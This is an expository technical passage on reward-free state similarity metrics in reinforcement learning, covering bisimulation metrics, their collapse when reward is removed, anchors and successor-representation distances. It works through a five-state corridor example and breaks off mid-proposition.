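# State similarity from dynamics alone, and what it can guarantee about value

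## States, values and distances between states

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from a numerical reward. The agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so it has to treat some situations as alike and apply in one what it learned in another. A state metric quantifies this likeness by assigning a distance to any two states of the agent's environment. Many state metrics compare the rewards that two states yield. A metric can also ignore reward and compare only the dynamics, which are how the agent's actions move it from state to state. Such a metric is available before anyone has specified a reward, but it is less obvious what it implies about value, which is how much reward the agent can expect from each state.

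### Markov decision processes and value

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward and a discount factor. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the agent lands in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The reward r(s, a) is the number the agent receives for that step. "Markov" means that both depend only on the current state and action. A reward-free MDP is an MDP with no reward specified.

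A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns an action (or a probability for each action) to every state. The value of a state under a fixed policy, V^π(s), is the expected discounted sum of all future rewards when the agent starts in s and follows π. Discounting reduces the weight of later rewards by a factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. A reward one step ahead is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps ahead by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its size. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026) caution in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* that researchers often discount for mathematical convenience, and that doing so can bias the objective towards short-term reward.

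Values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. For a policy that picks one action per state it reads

V^π(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. In words, the value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted average value of wherever the agent lands next.

The optimal value V*(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves from s. The Q-value Q*(s, a) is what the agent can expect if it takes action a first and acts optimally from then on:

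Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′), and V*(s) = max over a of Q*(s, a).

If we start with a guess of zero for every state and apply these two formulas repeatedly, the guesses converge to V*.

The running example is a corridor of five states in a row, numbered 1 to 5. The agent has two actions, left and right, and each moves it one state over. There is a wall at each end, so left in state 1 and right in state 5 leave the agent where it is. Suppose that every step in state 5 yields reward 1, every other step yields 0, and γ = 0.9. An agent in state 5 does best to keep choosing right forever, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The optimal value is multiplied by 0.9 for each step away from state 5.

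| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value of right (also the optimal value) | 6.561 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| Q-value of left | 5.905 | 5.905 | 6.561 | 7.29 | 9.1 |

Under the policy "always go left", by contrast, states 1 to 4 have value 0 and state 5 has value 1, because the agent collects one reward in state 5 and never returns.

### Kinds of distance

A metric d on the states satisfies four conditions. Distances are never negative, the distance from s to s′ equals the distance from s′ to s, the distance between two states is zero exactly when they are the same state, and a detour through a third state is never shorter than the direct distance (the triangle inequality). In the corridor, the number of steps between two states is a metric, and states 1 and 4 are 3 apart.

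Unlike a metric, a pseudometric can give distinct states distance zero. For example, the difference in immediate reward puts states 1 to 4 at distance zero from one another and at distance 1 from state 5. Most of the literature uses "metric" for both, and the following sections do too.

A quasimetric is a metric that does not require symmetry. If the corridor had a ledge between states 3 and 4 that the agent could drop down but not climb, the number of steps from 3 to 4 would be 1 and the number from 4 to 3 would be infinite. Directed distances are also useful in bisimulation theory, where Zurek and colleagues construct some that stay finite in certain undiscounted problems.

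Any guarantee that nearby states have similar values is a statement of Lipschitz continuity. A function f on the states is Lipschitz with respect to a distance d if some constant L satisfies |f(s) − f(s′)| ≤ L · d(s, s′) for every pair of states. Whether this holds for the optimal value depends on the choice of d. In the corridor, it holds with L = 1 when d is the number of cells between states, because the values of neighbouring states never differ by more than 1. It doesn't hold for any L when d is the difference in reward, because states 1 and 4 are then at distance zero but have values 6.561 and 9.

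Actions can have uncertain outcomes, so comparing states by where they lead requires a distance between probability distributions. The Wasserstein distance, also known as the Kantorovich metric, is the least total work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability as if it were earth, where moving an amount m from s to s′ takes m · d(s, s′) work. Suppose one action leads to state 1 for certain, and another leads to state 1 or state 3 with probability one half each. Turning the first distribution into the second means moving half the probability across two cells, so the distance is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

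Total variation, a simpler measure, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It does not depend on how far apart the outcomes are. "Certainly state 1" is at total variation 1 from both "certainly state 2" and "certainly state 5", while the Wasserstein distances are 1 and 4. The Wasserstein distance also limits differences in expected value. If a function has Lipschitz constant 1, its expected values under two distributions differ by at most the Wasserstein distance between them.

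### The bisimulation metric

Computer scientists call two states of an MDP bisimilar if every action yields the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to the same groups of bisimilar states. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that first appeared in 2004, objected that this is too brittle. If one state leads to a prize with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.51, the two are not bisimilar, although for practical purposes they are worth the same. The paper's remedy was a distance that measures how far two states are from being bisimilar. In the form that Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, use, it is

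d(s, s′) = max over a of { |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ W(P(· | s, a), P(· | s′, a)) },

where W is the Wasserstein distance with d itself as the cost of transport. The definition is recursive: two states are close if each action gives them similar rewards now and sends them to states that are themselves close. One can compute d in the same way as V*, starting from zero everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly. There is exactly one solution, because each application shrinks the disagreement between any two candidate distances by at least the factor γ.

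For every pair of states, |V*(s) − V*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′), which *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states as V* being 1-Lipschitz in d. The proof is by induction on the rounds of the two computations. The value estimates and the distances all start at zero, so the inequality holds at the start. Suppose it holds after n rounds. In the next round, the values of s and s′ differ by at most the largest difference that any single action makes, which is a difference in reward plus γ times a difference in the expected value of the next state. The value estimates are 1-Lipschitz in the current distances by assumption, so the difference in expected value is at most the Wasserstein distance. The sum is then at most the distance after n + 1 rounds, so the inequality holds after every round and in the limit.

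The bound can be loose. In the corridor, states 4 and 5 differ in value by 1, but their bisimulation distance is about 5.26 because the metric takes a maximum over actions. Going left from both states leads to states 3 and 4, and going right from there leads back to 4 and 5. Alternating between the two actions therefore produces a reward difference of 1 on every second step, which gives a distance of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.26. An agent seeking reward would not act this way. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, call the metric conservative because it separates any two states that some sequence of actions can tell apart.

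A fixed-policy variant replaces the maximum with the actions that one policy takes, so its bound covers only that policy. For the policy "always go right", the distance between states 4 and 5 is exactly 1, and the distance between states 1 and 5 is 3.439, which is again exactly the difference in value.

### Preserving values and preserving choices

A metric might preserve the values of states, the ranking of the actions available in each state, or the optimal policy, meaning just the best action in each state. In the corridor, right is better than left in all five states, so a metric that has to preserve only the ranking or the best action may put all five at distance zero. If it has to preserve values, there must be a positive distance between every two of them.

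Equal values do not imply the same best action either. With a second reward of 1 in state 1, at the other end of the corridor, states 2 and 4 both have value 9, but the best action is left in state 2 and right in state 4. Two states are interchangeable in both value and best action only if their Q-values are equal for every action.

*Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions* (Cao and Zhou, 2024) orders three ways two states can match, from strongest to weakest. Equal Q-values imply equal differences between actions, and equal differences imply the same best action, but neither converse holds. With two actions, Q-values of (4, 7) and (0, 3) have the same difference but are not equal. Q-values of (0, 2) and (0, 5) share a best action, but choosing the wrong action loses 2 in one state and 5 in the other. Having the same ranking of actions is weaker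 than having equal differences and stronger than sharing a best action. With three actions, for example, (5, 4, 0) and (5, 0, 4) share a best action but have different second-best actions.

When the distance is zero, the bisimulation metric covers all of these, because Le Lan and colleagues show that Q* is also 1-Lipschitz in it. At a small positive distance ε, each Q-value can differ by up to ε between the two states, so the best action in one state is certain to be best in the other only if its Q-value exceeds the next-best action's by more than 2ε.

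Other metrics are designed to give only part of this guarantee. The lax bisimulation metric lets an action in one state match a different action in the other, so it puts states 2 and 4 of the two-reward corridor at distance zero. It bounds differences in V* but not in Q*. Le Lan and colleagues tested six metrics on 100 randomly generated MDPs with 200 states and five actions each. They took the true values of a sample of states and gave every other state the value of its nearest neighbour in the sample. The lax metric was the best of the six at filling in V*, but it could not generalise from the sample to fill in Q*.

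Preserving the best action in each state is not enough for planning. Cao and Zhou give a case with two states, one rich and one poor, whose Q-values are (100, 101) and (0, 1), so the best action and its margin are the same in both. In an earlier state, one action leads to the rich state with no immediate reward, and another leads to the poor state with an immediate reward of 50. At γ = 0.9, these actions are worth 90.9 and 50.9. An agent that has merged the rich and poor states assigns the same future value to both actions, so it chooses the one with the immediate reward of 50. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a dissertation on how agents can simplify their models, places this kind of merging in a longer ordering by strictness that Li, Walsh and Littman proved in 2006. At the strict end, an agent merges states only if their rewards and their transitions between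 merged groups agree, which preserves the Q-values of every policy.

### Reasons to leave reward out

All the distances in the corridor above depend on the reward and change with it. If state 1 instead yields a reward of 10 and state 5 yields nothing, states 1 and 2 have values of 100 and 90. The difference of 10 exceeds their old bisimulation distance of 3.84, so the old metric no longer bounds it, even though the transitions are the same. An agent that will face many tasks in the same environment would have to compute a new metric for each.

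Reward may also be unknown. An agent that starts in state 1 of the corridor observes only zero rewards before it reaches state 5, and until then a metric based on observed rewards cannot distinguish the states it has visited. Tasks with rare rewards are common, and a similarity measure would help most in these tasks because the agent has little else to guide its exploration.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives a further reason. It considers an agent whose programmers defined its utility function (its measure of how good each outcome is) over the states of its initial model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, it cannot evaluate the new states until it translates its utility function to apply to them. The programmers could avoid this problem by defining utility over the agent's raw percepts, which stay the same from model to model,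 but percepts are only a proxy for what happens in the world, which is what the programmers care about.

The bisimulation metric does not supply the translation. Tao and colleagues extend it to pairs of states from two different MDPs, with a matching bound on the difference in optimal value, but their formula contains the rewards of both MDPs, and the agent lacks the reward on the new states. It does have the transitions in both the old model and the new one, but if the reward term is simply deleted from the formula, every distance shrinks to zero. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this collapse for environments without reward in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*.

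## What is left to compare when reward is removed

Without its reward term, the bisimulation recursion reads

d(s, s′) = γ · max over a of W(P(· | s, a), P(· | s′, a)),

where W still uses d itself as the cost of transport. Setting every distance to zero solves this equation. To see that no other bounded solution exists, let D be the largest distance between any two states. Moving one unit of probability costs at most D, so no Wasserstein distance exceeds D, and the right-hand side is at most γD for every pair. For the pair that is farthest apart, the left-hand side is D. Hence D ≤ γD, and since γ is less than 1, D must be zero.

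The same thing happens if we compute the distances round by round. Suppose we initially set the distance between every two distinct states of the corridor to 1. For any two distinct states, at least one action leads to two distinct states (going right from states 1 and 2, for example, leads to 2 and 3), so each round multiplies every distance by exactly 0.9. After 10 rounds every distance is about 0.35, and after 100 rounds it is below 0.00003.

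This is true even though the corridor's transitions differ from state to state. The recursion counts two states as different only if they lead to states that already differ, and without reward no states differ to begin with. Exact bisimilarity has the same problem. If we put all states in one group, every action leads from every state to that group with probability 1, so all states are bisimilar.

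Removing the discount does not help much. At γ = 1, the recursion can have infinitely many solutions, as Zurek and colleagues warn. In the corridor, any constant distance between distinct states solves it. They get a unique answer by defining the metric as the value of a game. One player chooses actions to expose reward differences between the two states, and the other pairs up the possible next states to keep later differences small. The payoff is the sum of the reward differences, so with no reward the distance is again zero.

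### Collapse in learned representations

An agent that learns from camera images can train an encoder, a neural network that turns each observation into a vector, so that distances between vectors match bisimulation distances. The encoder replaces a table of distances, which the agent can't compute because it can't list its states. Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), an algorithm by Amy Zhang and colleagues, uses the fixed-policy metric and trains the encoder and the policy at the same time. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) analyses what happens to such an encoder when rewards are sparse.

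They start from a bound on all distances. With the reward term in place, the argument above gives D ≤ (largest reward difference) + γD, so D is at most the largest reward difference divided by 1 − γ. For a fixed policy, only the rewards that policy collects count. Suppose the corridor gave a reward of 1 only for choosing right in state 5. The policy "always go left" would never collect it, so that policy's metric would put all five states at distance zero, although the metric that takes a maximum over actions would still separate them.

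In environments without randomness, if two states are drawn independently from the distribution of states that the policy visits in the long run, their average distance is exactly their average reward difference divided by 1 − γ. This is because the distance between two states is their reward difference plus γ times the distance between their successors, and the successors follow the same distribution. If the agent's rewards hardly vary, its encodings are therefore proportionally close together. During training on a pole-balancing task, the measured ratio between the two averages settled at the predicted value.

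If the encoder maps every observation to nearly the same vector, the policy cannot distinguish states, so the agent is unlikely to find the rewards that would separate the vectors again. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also describe the opposite failure, in which the learned dynamics model predicts vectors outside the encoder's range and the distances grow without limit.

They made three changes to DBC:

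- A cap on the length of the vectors, set from the bound on D, prevents the explosion.
- An intrinsic reward, which pays the agent for reaching states that its model predicted badly, restores some differences in reward.
- An inverse model, which predicts the action taken from the encodings before and after it, penalises the encoder for discarding what the agent can control.

In the pole-balancing task, the range of pole angles that earns reward was shrunk to 1% of its usual size. DBC did badly, while Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm with no bisimulation term, solved the task. Capping the vectors alone brought DBC level with Soft Actor-Critic. When irrelevant noise was added to the observations, Soft Actor-Critic failed too, but DBC with the cap and intrinsic reward still succeeded. In a second task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, every method without intrinsic reward scored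 near zero. DBC with the cap and intrinsic reward solved it, and adding the inverse model made learning faster and more stable.

These results are better evidence of explosion than of collapse. The encodings that went wrong in the pole-balancing task had exploded. Soft Actor-Critic without intrinsic reward also failed the hill task, so at least part of the difficulty there was finding any reward. The case for collapse rests more on the mathematics and the measured ratio.

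Liang and colleagues instead propose replacing the observed reward difference with the difference between two random draws from a reward predictor whose noise never falls below a set level. They prove that distances then stay above zero on average, even where all rewards are zero. However, noise of the same size everywhere adds the same amount to the distance between every two states, so it can't by itself distinguish similar states from dissimilar ones. The distances can do so only if the predictor's average or its uncertainty varies from state to state.

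### Anchors

Of these remedies, only the inverse model tells states apart without any reward, real or invented. An anchor is whatever a metric uses for this purpose in place of reward. In the recursion it takes the form of a base difference b:

d(s, s′) = b(s, s′) + γ · max over a of W(P(· | s, a), P(· | s′, a)).

By the same shrinking argument as before, there is exactly one bounded solution for any bounded b, but it may not be useful. Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* that their recursion converges even if the base encoder maps all states to zero.

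Three anchors are common.

| Anchor | Two states differ immediately if | Measures that use it |
|---|---|---|
| State identity | they are not the same state | Successor representation, temporal distance |
| Actions | telling them apart helps to predict the agent's actions | Inverse models, action-bisimulation |
| Sensor readings | the agent's sensors read differently in them | Predictive state representations, encoders trained to reconstruct images |

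The successor representation records how often the agent can expect to visit each state, and temporal distance is the number of steps needed to reach one state from another. Both require us to identify which state the agent is in. Predictive state representations describe a state by the sensor readings that would follow various sequences of actions, so they need only the readings.

An anchor has to separate at least one pair of states, but it does not have to separate every pair, because the recursion spreads differences from pair to pair through the transitions. Suppose a sensor in the corridor reads "wall" in states 1 and 5 and "no wall" in the other three. States 2 and 3 have the same reading, but going left from them leads to states 1 and 2, whose readings differ. States 1 and 5 also have the same reading, but going right from them leads to states 2 and 5, whose readings differ. The recursion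 therefore puts all five states at positive distances from one another.

### The smallest metric for a class of rewards

To judge what an anchor can guarantee about value, we need to say for which rewards the guarantee should hold. Let R be a reward class, which is a set of reward functions, and let V_r be the value function for reward r. V_r can be the optimal value or the value under a fixed policy. Define

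d_R(s, s′) = the largest |V_r(s) − V_r(s′)| over all r in R.

(If no reward attains the largest difference, we take the least upper bound.)

This is a pseudometric. The triangle inequality holds because it holds for the value differences of each reward separately. By construction, d_R bounds the value difference between any two states for every reward in R, and it is the smallest pseudometric that does so. Any other pseudometric d with this property must satisfy d(s, s′) ≥ d_R(s, s′), because d_R(s, s′) is the largest of the differences that d(s, s′) has to bound.

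Adding rewards to the class never decreases the distances. If the class has no limit on the size of rewards, d_R is infinite for any two states that some reward separates, because doubling a reward doubles the difference in value. If R contains only constant rewards, every state has the same value and d_R is zero everywhere, so the collapsed metric from the start of this section is correct for that class.

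Similar constructions hold the reward fixed and use a class of policies or value functions. Le Lan and colleagues take the largest difference in Q-values over all policies. They suspect that this is hard to compute exactly, but an approximation from 50 sampled policies filled in missing values of Q* better than the bisimulation metric did. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, takes a class of value functions and asks how much the values of two state-action pairs can differ after one application of the Bellman equation. If the class contains all value functions between a fixed minimum and maximum, the smallest distance that bounds this difference for the whole class is the difference in reward plus a multiple of the total variation between the next-state distributions. Total variation is the Wasserstein distance when any two distinct states are at distance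 1, so the anchor in this case is state identity.

### Anchors as choices of reward class

The link between state identity and rewards is easiest to see with goals. Each state g defines a reward that is 1 in g and 0 elsewhere. Two distinct states differ in immediate reward by 1 if g is one of them and by 0 otherwise, so the largest difference over all g is 1 for distinct states and 0 for a state and itself. This is the state-identity anchor. The successor representation fits this reading because the expected discounted number of visits to g is the value of the reward for g.

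Other classes of reward functions have the same anchor. The largest contains every state reward function whose maximum and minimum differ by at most 1. The next section derives the distance this class gives for a fixed policy.

Putting the state-identity anchor into the recursion gives a metric that bounds the difference in optimal value for every goal reward, but not the smallest such metric. The induction that proved the original bound still works, because it only needs the base difference to be at least as large as the difference in reward. But in the corridor the recursion puts every two distinct states at distance 10, because some sequence of actions keeps them distinct forever and the recursion adds a discounted 1 at every step. The smallest metric for the optimal values of the five goal rewards puts states 1 and 2 at distance 1, and states 1 and 5 at distance 3.439. The recursion's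 distances are therefore far too large, and here they don't distinguish near states from far ones. They are too large because the recursion adds up the differences from each step even if a different goal reward accounts for each one, or if the same reward favours first one state and then the other, so that the gains largely cancel.

Sensor readings work the same way, with one reward per possible reading instead of one per state. The matching class consists of rewards that depend only on the readings. This class can be too narrow if the designers care about something the sensors don't measure, and it can also include many rewards that nobody cares about. When Rudolph and colleagues played video clips behind a maze, an encoder trained to reconstruct images grouped states with similar backgrounds, largely regardless of the agent's position.

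A base difference defined from actions formally corresponds to a class of rewards, but the class is strange. Rudolph and colleagues give each state a code that contains as little information as possible while still letting an inverse model predict the agent's actions as well as it could from the full states. The base difference between two states is the distance between their codes, which equals the largest difference in immediate reward over all rewards that vary no faster than the code.

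In the corridor, however, the code needs only three labels: A for states 1 and 4, B for states 2 and 5, and C for state 3. A step from A to B is always a step right, a step from B to A is always a step left, and the other label changes also identify the direction. Because states 1 and 4 have the same label, a reward in the matching class must be equal in both. The class therefore includes a reward for being in either state 1 or state 4, but excludes a reward for being in state 1 alone, which is a much more natural task.

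The recursion of Rudolph and colleagues also averages over uniformly random actions instead of taking the maximum. They intend the average to cover all policies, but for rewards in the matching class, and after rescaling, it only bounds differences in the value of acting at random. For example, two states might each have 100 actions, 99 of which lead to the same zero-value state from both. The last action leads to a prize from one state and to the zero-value state from the other. The average gives that action a weight of 1/100, although the optimal values differ by the prize's full discounted value.

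An encoding learned without reward can also omit things the agent can't influence, even when reward depends on them. Rudolph and colleagues prove, under assumptions that include random actions during data collection, that their encoding contains no information about features that evolve independently of the agent's actions and of everything those actions affect. If a lamp in the corridor switches on and off by itself, "state 3 with the lamp on" and "state 3 with the lamp off" are at distance zero. If the agent receives reward only while the lamp is on, the two states would have different values. The paper gives the example of a task where the goal is part of the observation, but the encoding omits it because the agent can't move it. To address this, they keep training the encoder once the agent starts to receive reward.

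The code can even omit things that the agent does control. Rudolph and colleagues describe a screen that displays the agent's last action in one corner. An inverse model can predict every action from that corner alone, so the encoder need not record where the agent is, and rewards for reaching a place fall outside the class.

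## Successor representation: comparing states by where they lead

For a fixed policy, the smallest metric that covers every state reward of limited size has an exact formula. It uses the successor representation, a table of how often the agent can expect to visit each state from each starting state. Dayan (1993) introduced the table in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* to help agents estimate values, and argued that how an agent generalises between states should depend on how similar their successors are. Physical closeness can be a misleading guide to this similarity. In a navigation example in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021), walls mean that an agent at point A can reach point B much sooner than point C, so the successor representation puts A closer to B than to C, regardless of their coordinates.

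### Visits and values

Fix a policy, and let P be the matrix whose entry in row s and column x is the probability that the agent moves from s to x in one step. The entries of Pⁿ are then the probabilities for n steps. The successor representation is

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. (If we multiply the series by I − γP, everything cancels except I.) The entry M(s, x) is the expected discounted number of visits to x when the agent starts in s, and the starting moment counts as a visit to s. Every row adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9.

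For the policy "always go right" in the corridor, M is:

| Starting state | Visits to 1 | Visits to 2 | Visits to 3 | Visits to 4 | Visits to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 6.561 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 7.29 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose that reward depends only on the current state. If we group the terms of the discounted sum that defines V(s) by state instead of by time, each state x contributes its reward times the discounted visits to it. Hence

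V(s) = Σ M(s, x) r(x), or V = Mr for short,

where the sum runs over all states x. With a reward of 1 in state 5, this gives the last column of the table, which matches the optimal values from the start of the report. If the reward moves to state 4, the values are in the column for state 4, and nothing about the dynamics needs recalculating.

### Learning the table from experience

An agent that doesn't know P can learn M by temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate for each state towards what the next state implies. After a step from s to s′, the agent makes this update for every state x:

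M(s, x) ← M(s, x) + η [ 1(s = x) + γM(s′, x) − M(s, x) ].

Here η is the learning rate, and 1(s = x) is 1 if s and x are the same state and 0 otherwise. The term in square brackets is an error in predicting states rather than rewards (*A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments*, 2019).

Each column of M is the value function for a reward of 1 in one state, so learning M means learning many value functions in parallel. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021) show in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* that, with a table and one fixed reward, this is no faster than learning the values directly, because both methods give the same estimates. However, the agent can learn M before it has seen any reward. They also derive an update that doubles the length of the paths the agent knows by joining them end to end, whereas the ordinary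 update adds one step. The new update works less well with noisy samples.

When states are continuous, the chance of visiting any exact state is usually zero, so a table of visits no longer works. The successor measure M(s, X) instead gives the expected discounted time that the agent spends in a region X after starting from s, and value is the integral of reward against this measure. *CrossBFM* (2026) uses this formula to control humanoid robots with different bodies. Blier and colleagues train a network to estimate the density of visits to x from s, relative to how common x is in the data. If they rewarded the agent only for reaching one exact state, it would never receive the reward. Their update avoids this problem by using the agent's current state as a target, since the agent has always just reached it.

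They describe the learned density as a directed similarity because it is high when x often lies in the future of s, which is different from comparing two rows of M. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) tests a similarity score made from predicted visits in an agent that learns to reach goals. When the agent had only LiDAR range readings, the score was less effective at short range than the paper's own measure, which the agent learned from its trajectories. This result concerns a network's estimate, so it is not evidence against the exact distance between rows.

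### The largest difference in value

Take any two states s and s′ and consider every reward between −1 and 1. The largest difference in value is the sum of absolute differences between their rows:

max over r of |V_r(s) − V_r(s′)| = Σ |M(s, x) − M(s′, x)|.

The difference in value between s and s′ is Σ (M(s, x) − M(s′, x)) r(x). Since no reward exceeds 1 in size, the difference is at most Σ |M(s, x) − M(s′, x)|. It reaches this bound when r(x) = 1 wherever the agent expects more visits to x from s, and r(x) = −1 wherever it expects more from s′, because each term then equals |M(s, x) − M(s′, x)|.

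Under the chosen policy, this successor distance is therefore d_R, the smallest metric for the class of rewards between −1 and 1. In the corridor under "always go right", neighbouring states are 2 apart, and states 1 and 5 are 6.878 apart. For states 4 and 5, the value difference reaches its maximum of 2 when the reward is −1 in state 4 and 1 in state 5, which gives state 4 a value of 8 and state 5 a value of 10.

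Only the gap between the highest and lowest reward matters, because adding a constant to the reward shifts every value by the same amount. For rewards whose maximum and minimum differ by at most 1, the smallest metric is half the successor distance. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a dissertation by Alexander Turner, uses the same argument for rewards between any two limits b and c, which gives a factor of (c − b)/2.

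### Three pairs of states

Three small examples at γ = 0.9 show how this distance behaves.

- **Swapping states.** A leads to B and B leads to A. Starting from A, the agent visits A 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.263 times and B about 4.737 times. Starting from B, the numbers are reversed. The distance is 2 × 0.526 ≈ 1.053.
- **Identical futures.** C and D are different states with the same next-state distribution. Their rows differ only in the visit at the start, so the distance is 1 + 1 = 2.
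- **Absorbing states.** The agent stays in E forever if it starts there, and likewise in F. It makes 10 discounted visits to its own state and none to the other, so the distance is 20, the largest possible.

It may seem odd that C and D are not the closest pair, given that they lead to exactly the same place. The reason is that the distance compares total reward. With a reward of 1 in C and −1 in D, an agent in C gains an advantage of 2 now, and nothing that happens later reduces it. With a reward of 1 in A and −1 in B, an agent in A is ahead by 2 now but behind by 1.8 at the next step, then ahead by 1.62, and so on. These differences mostly cancel, leaving 2/(1 + γ) ≈ 1.053. (No two distinct states can be closer than this, as the next section shows.)

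The distance between C and D drops to zero if we count visits only from the next state on. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) counts this way, which suits rewards that the agent receives on arrival. *Shift Before You Learn* (2025) generalises this to counting from step k on, to make the successor measure easier to approximate with a simpler matrix. Any such shift leaves out the reward in the agent's current state, so C and D can be at distance zero even if their rewards differ.

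The table compares both ways of counting with the recursion from the previous section, applied to a single policy. The recursion's base difference is 2 because rewards of 1 and −1 differ by that much.

| Pair | Successor distance | Counting from the next state | Recursion with state identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping states | 1.053 | 1.053 | 20 |
| Identical futures | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Absorbing states | 20 | 20 | 20 |

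The recursion puts the swapping states as far apart as the absorbing ones because, as in the corridor, it doesn't allow a difference at one step to cancel a difference at another.

All three columns treat any two distinct states as entirely different. Even if E and F were identical empty rooms, the distance between them would still be 20. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) makes a similar point about total variation, which is zero only if two distributions agree on every state. The Wasserstein distance can ignore differences between states at distance zero, but it first requires a distance between states.

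### Dependence on the policy

M describes one policy, so the guarantee covers values under that policy only. Suppose an agent in state U can choose between an action that leads to G and an action that leads to H, while in state V both actions lead to H. The agent stays in G or H once it gets there. Under a random policy, its discounted visits starting from U are 1 to U, 4.5 to G and 4.5 to H. Starting from V, they are 1 to V and 9 to H. The successor distance between U and V is therefore 1 + 1 + 4.5 + 4.5 = 11. Now let the reward be 1 in G, −1 in H and 0 in U and V. The optimal values of U and V are 9 and −9, which differ by 18. The distance of 11 does not bound this difference because the random policy goes from U to G only half the time, while the optimal policy always does.

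*Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (2018) reports that Dayan had already hinted that the successor representation's dependence on a policy causes trouble when an agent has to choose actions, but not when it only has to estimate values.

Turner's dissertation bounds differences in optimal value using the largest successor distance over all policies. For any reward, some policy is optimal from every state, so the difference in optimal value between two states is their difference in value under that policy, which the successor distance for that policy bounds. The bound works well when the transitions force the two states' futures to overlap. For example, if every action in C and every action in D leads to the same next-state distribution, their distance is 2 under every policy.

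But the bound is useless in the corridor. Under the policy that goes right in state 5 and left everywhere else, an agent that starts in 5 stays there, while an agent that starts in 4 never visits 5, so the distance between the two states is 20. Every other pair of states is also 20 apart, because a similar policy exists for each. Yet for rewards between −1 and 1, the optimal values of neighbouring states differ by at most 2, because the agent can step from either one to the other.

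The dissertation conjectures that the maximum need only cover policies that produce the best pattern of visits for some reward. This restriction would not help with states 4 and 5. Let the reward be 1 in states 1 to 3, 0 in state 4 and 0.95 in state 5. The maximum would still cover the optimal policy for this reward, which goes left from 4 and stays in 5. Under that policy the two states' futures never overlap, but their values are 9 and 9.5. A value difference of 20 would require a quite different reward, for which the policy is not optimal.

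Another approach is to learn a successor measure for each of many policies. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the optimal Q-values for a reward follow from the successor measure of that reward's optimal policy. The agent's set of policies must therefore contain that optimal policy. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states both this condition and the need for data on all states and actions.

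Touati and colleagues test a method of this kind, called forward-backward representations. The method labels each policy with a vector z and approximates that policy's successor measure by multiplying two learned sets of features, one for the starting point and one for the destination. Given a reward, the agent computes a z from it and follows the matching policy without further training. If the approximation were exact, this policy would be optimal for every reward. With features of a fixed length d, it is exactly optimal only for a d-dimensional family of rewards. On 13 simulated control tasks, the method reached 85% of the performance of an agent trained for the given reward on the same data, provided that the data were good. This is strong evidence that successor measures are useful for many rewards, but the method chooses a new policy for each reward and does not produce a single distance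 between states that works for all of them.

An agent can sometimes choose well even from the values of random behaviour. In *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026), an agent picks the action with the highest value under a random walk. Suppose transitions are deterministic and there is a single goal with a positive reward. A state's value under the random walk is the average of its actions' values, so the best action is worth at least as much as the state. That action therefore either reaches the goal or leads to a state whose value is at least 1/γ times as large. Values cannot keep growing at that rate, so the agent reaches the goal from any state from which the random walk could.

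In a maze with 84 free cells and a goal that moved between two places, these agents kept a near-maximal return each time the goal moved, while two standard learning agents lost most of theirs. The guarantee fails when some rewards are positive and others are negative, and the agent can then get trapped. Even for a single goal, the guarantee is about which action to take, and it does not imply that the random walk's distances bound optimal values.

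### Adding up goals

*Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a different bound for any reward that depends only on the state. It treats each pair of a state s and a goal g as a task in which the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching g. Two tasks are close if the policy gets similar rewards in both and moves to tasks that are also close. This distance is the fixed-policy bisimulation metric applied to state-goal pairs, so it bounds the difference in value between any two tasks.

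To extend this to other rewards, they write a reward as a weighted sum of goals, where the weight α_g is the reward in state g. Their Proposition 6.5 is

|V_r(s) − V_r(s′)| ≤ Σ α_g d(s, g; s′, g),

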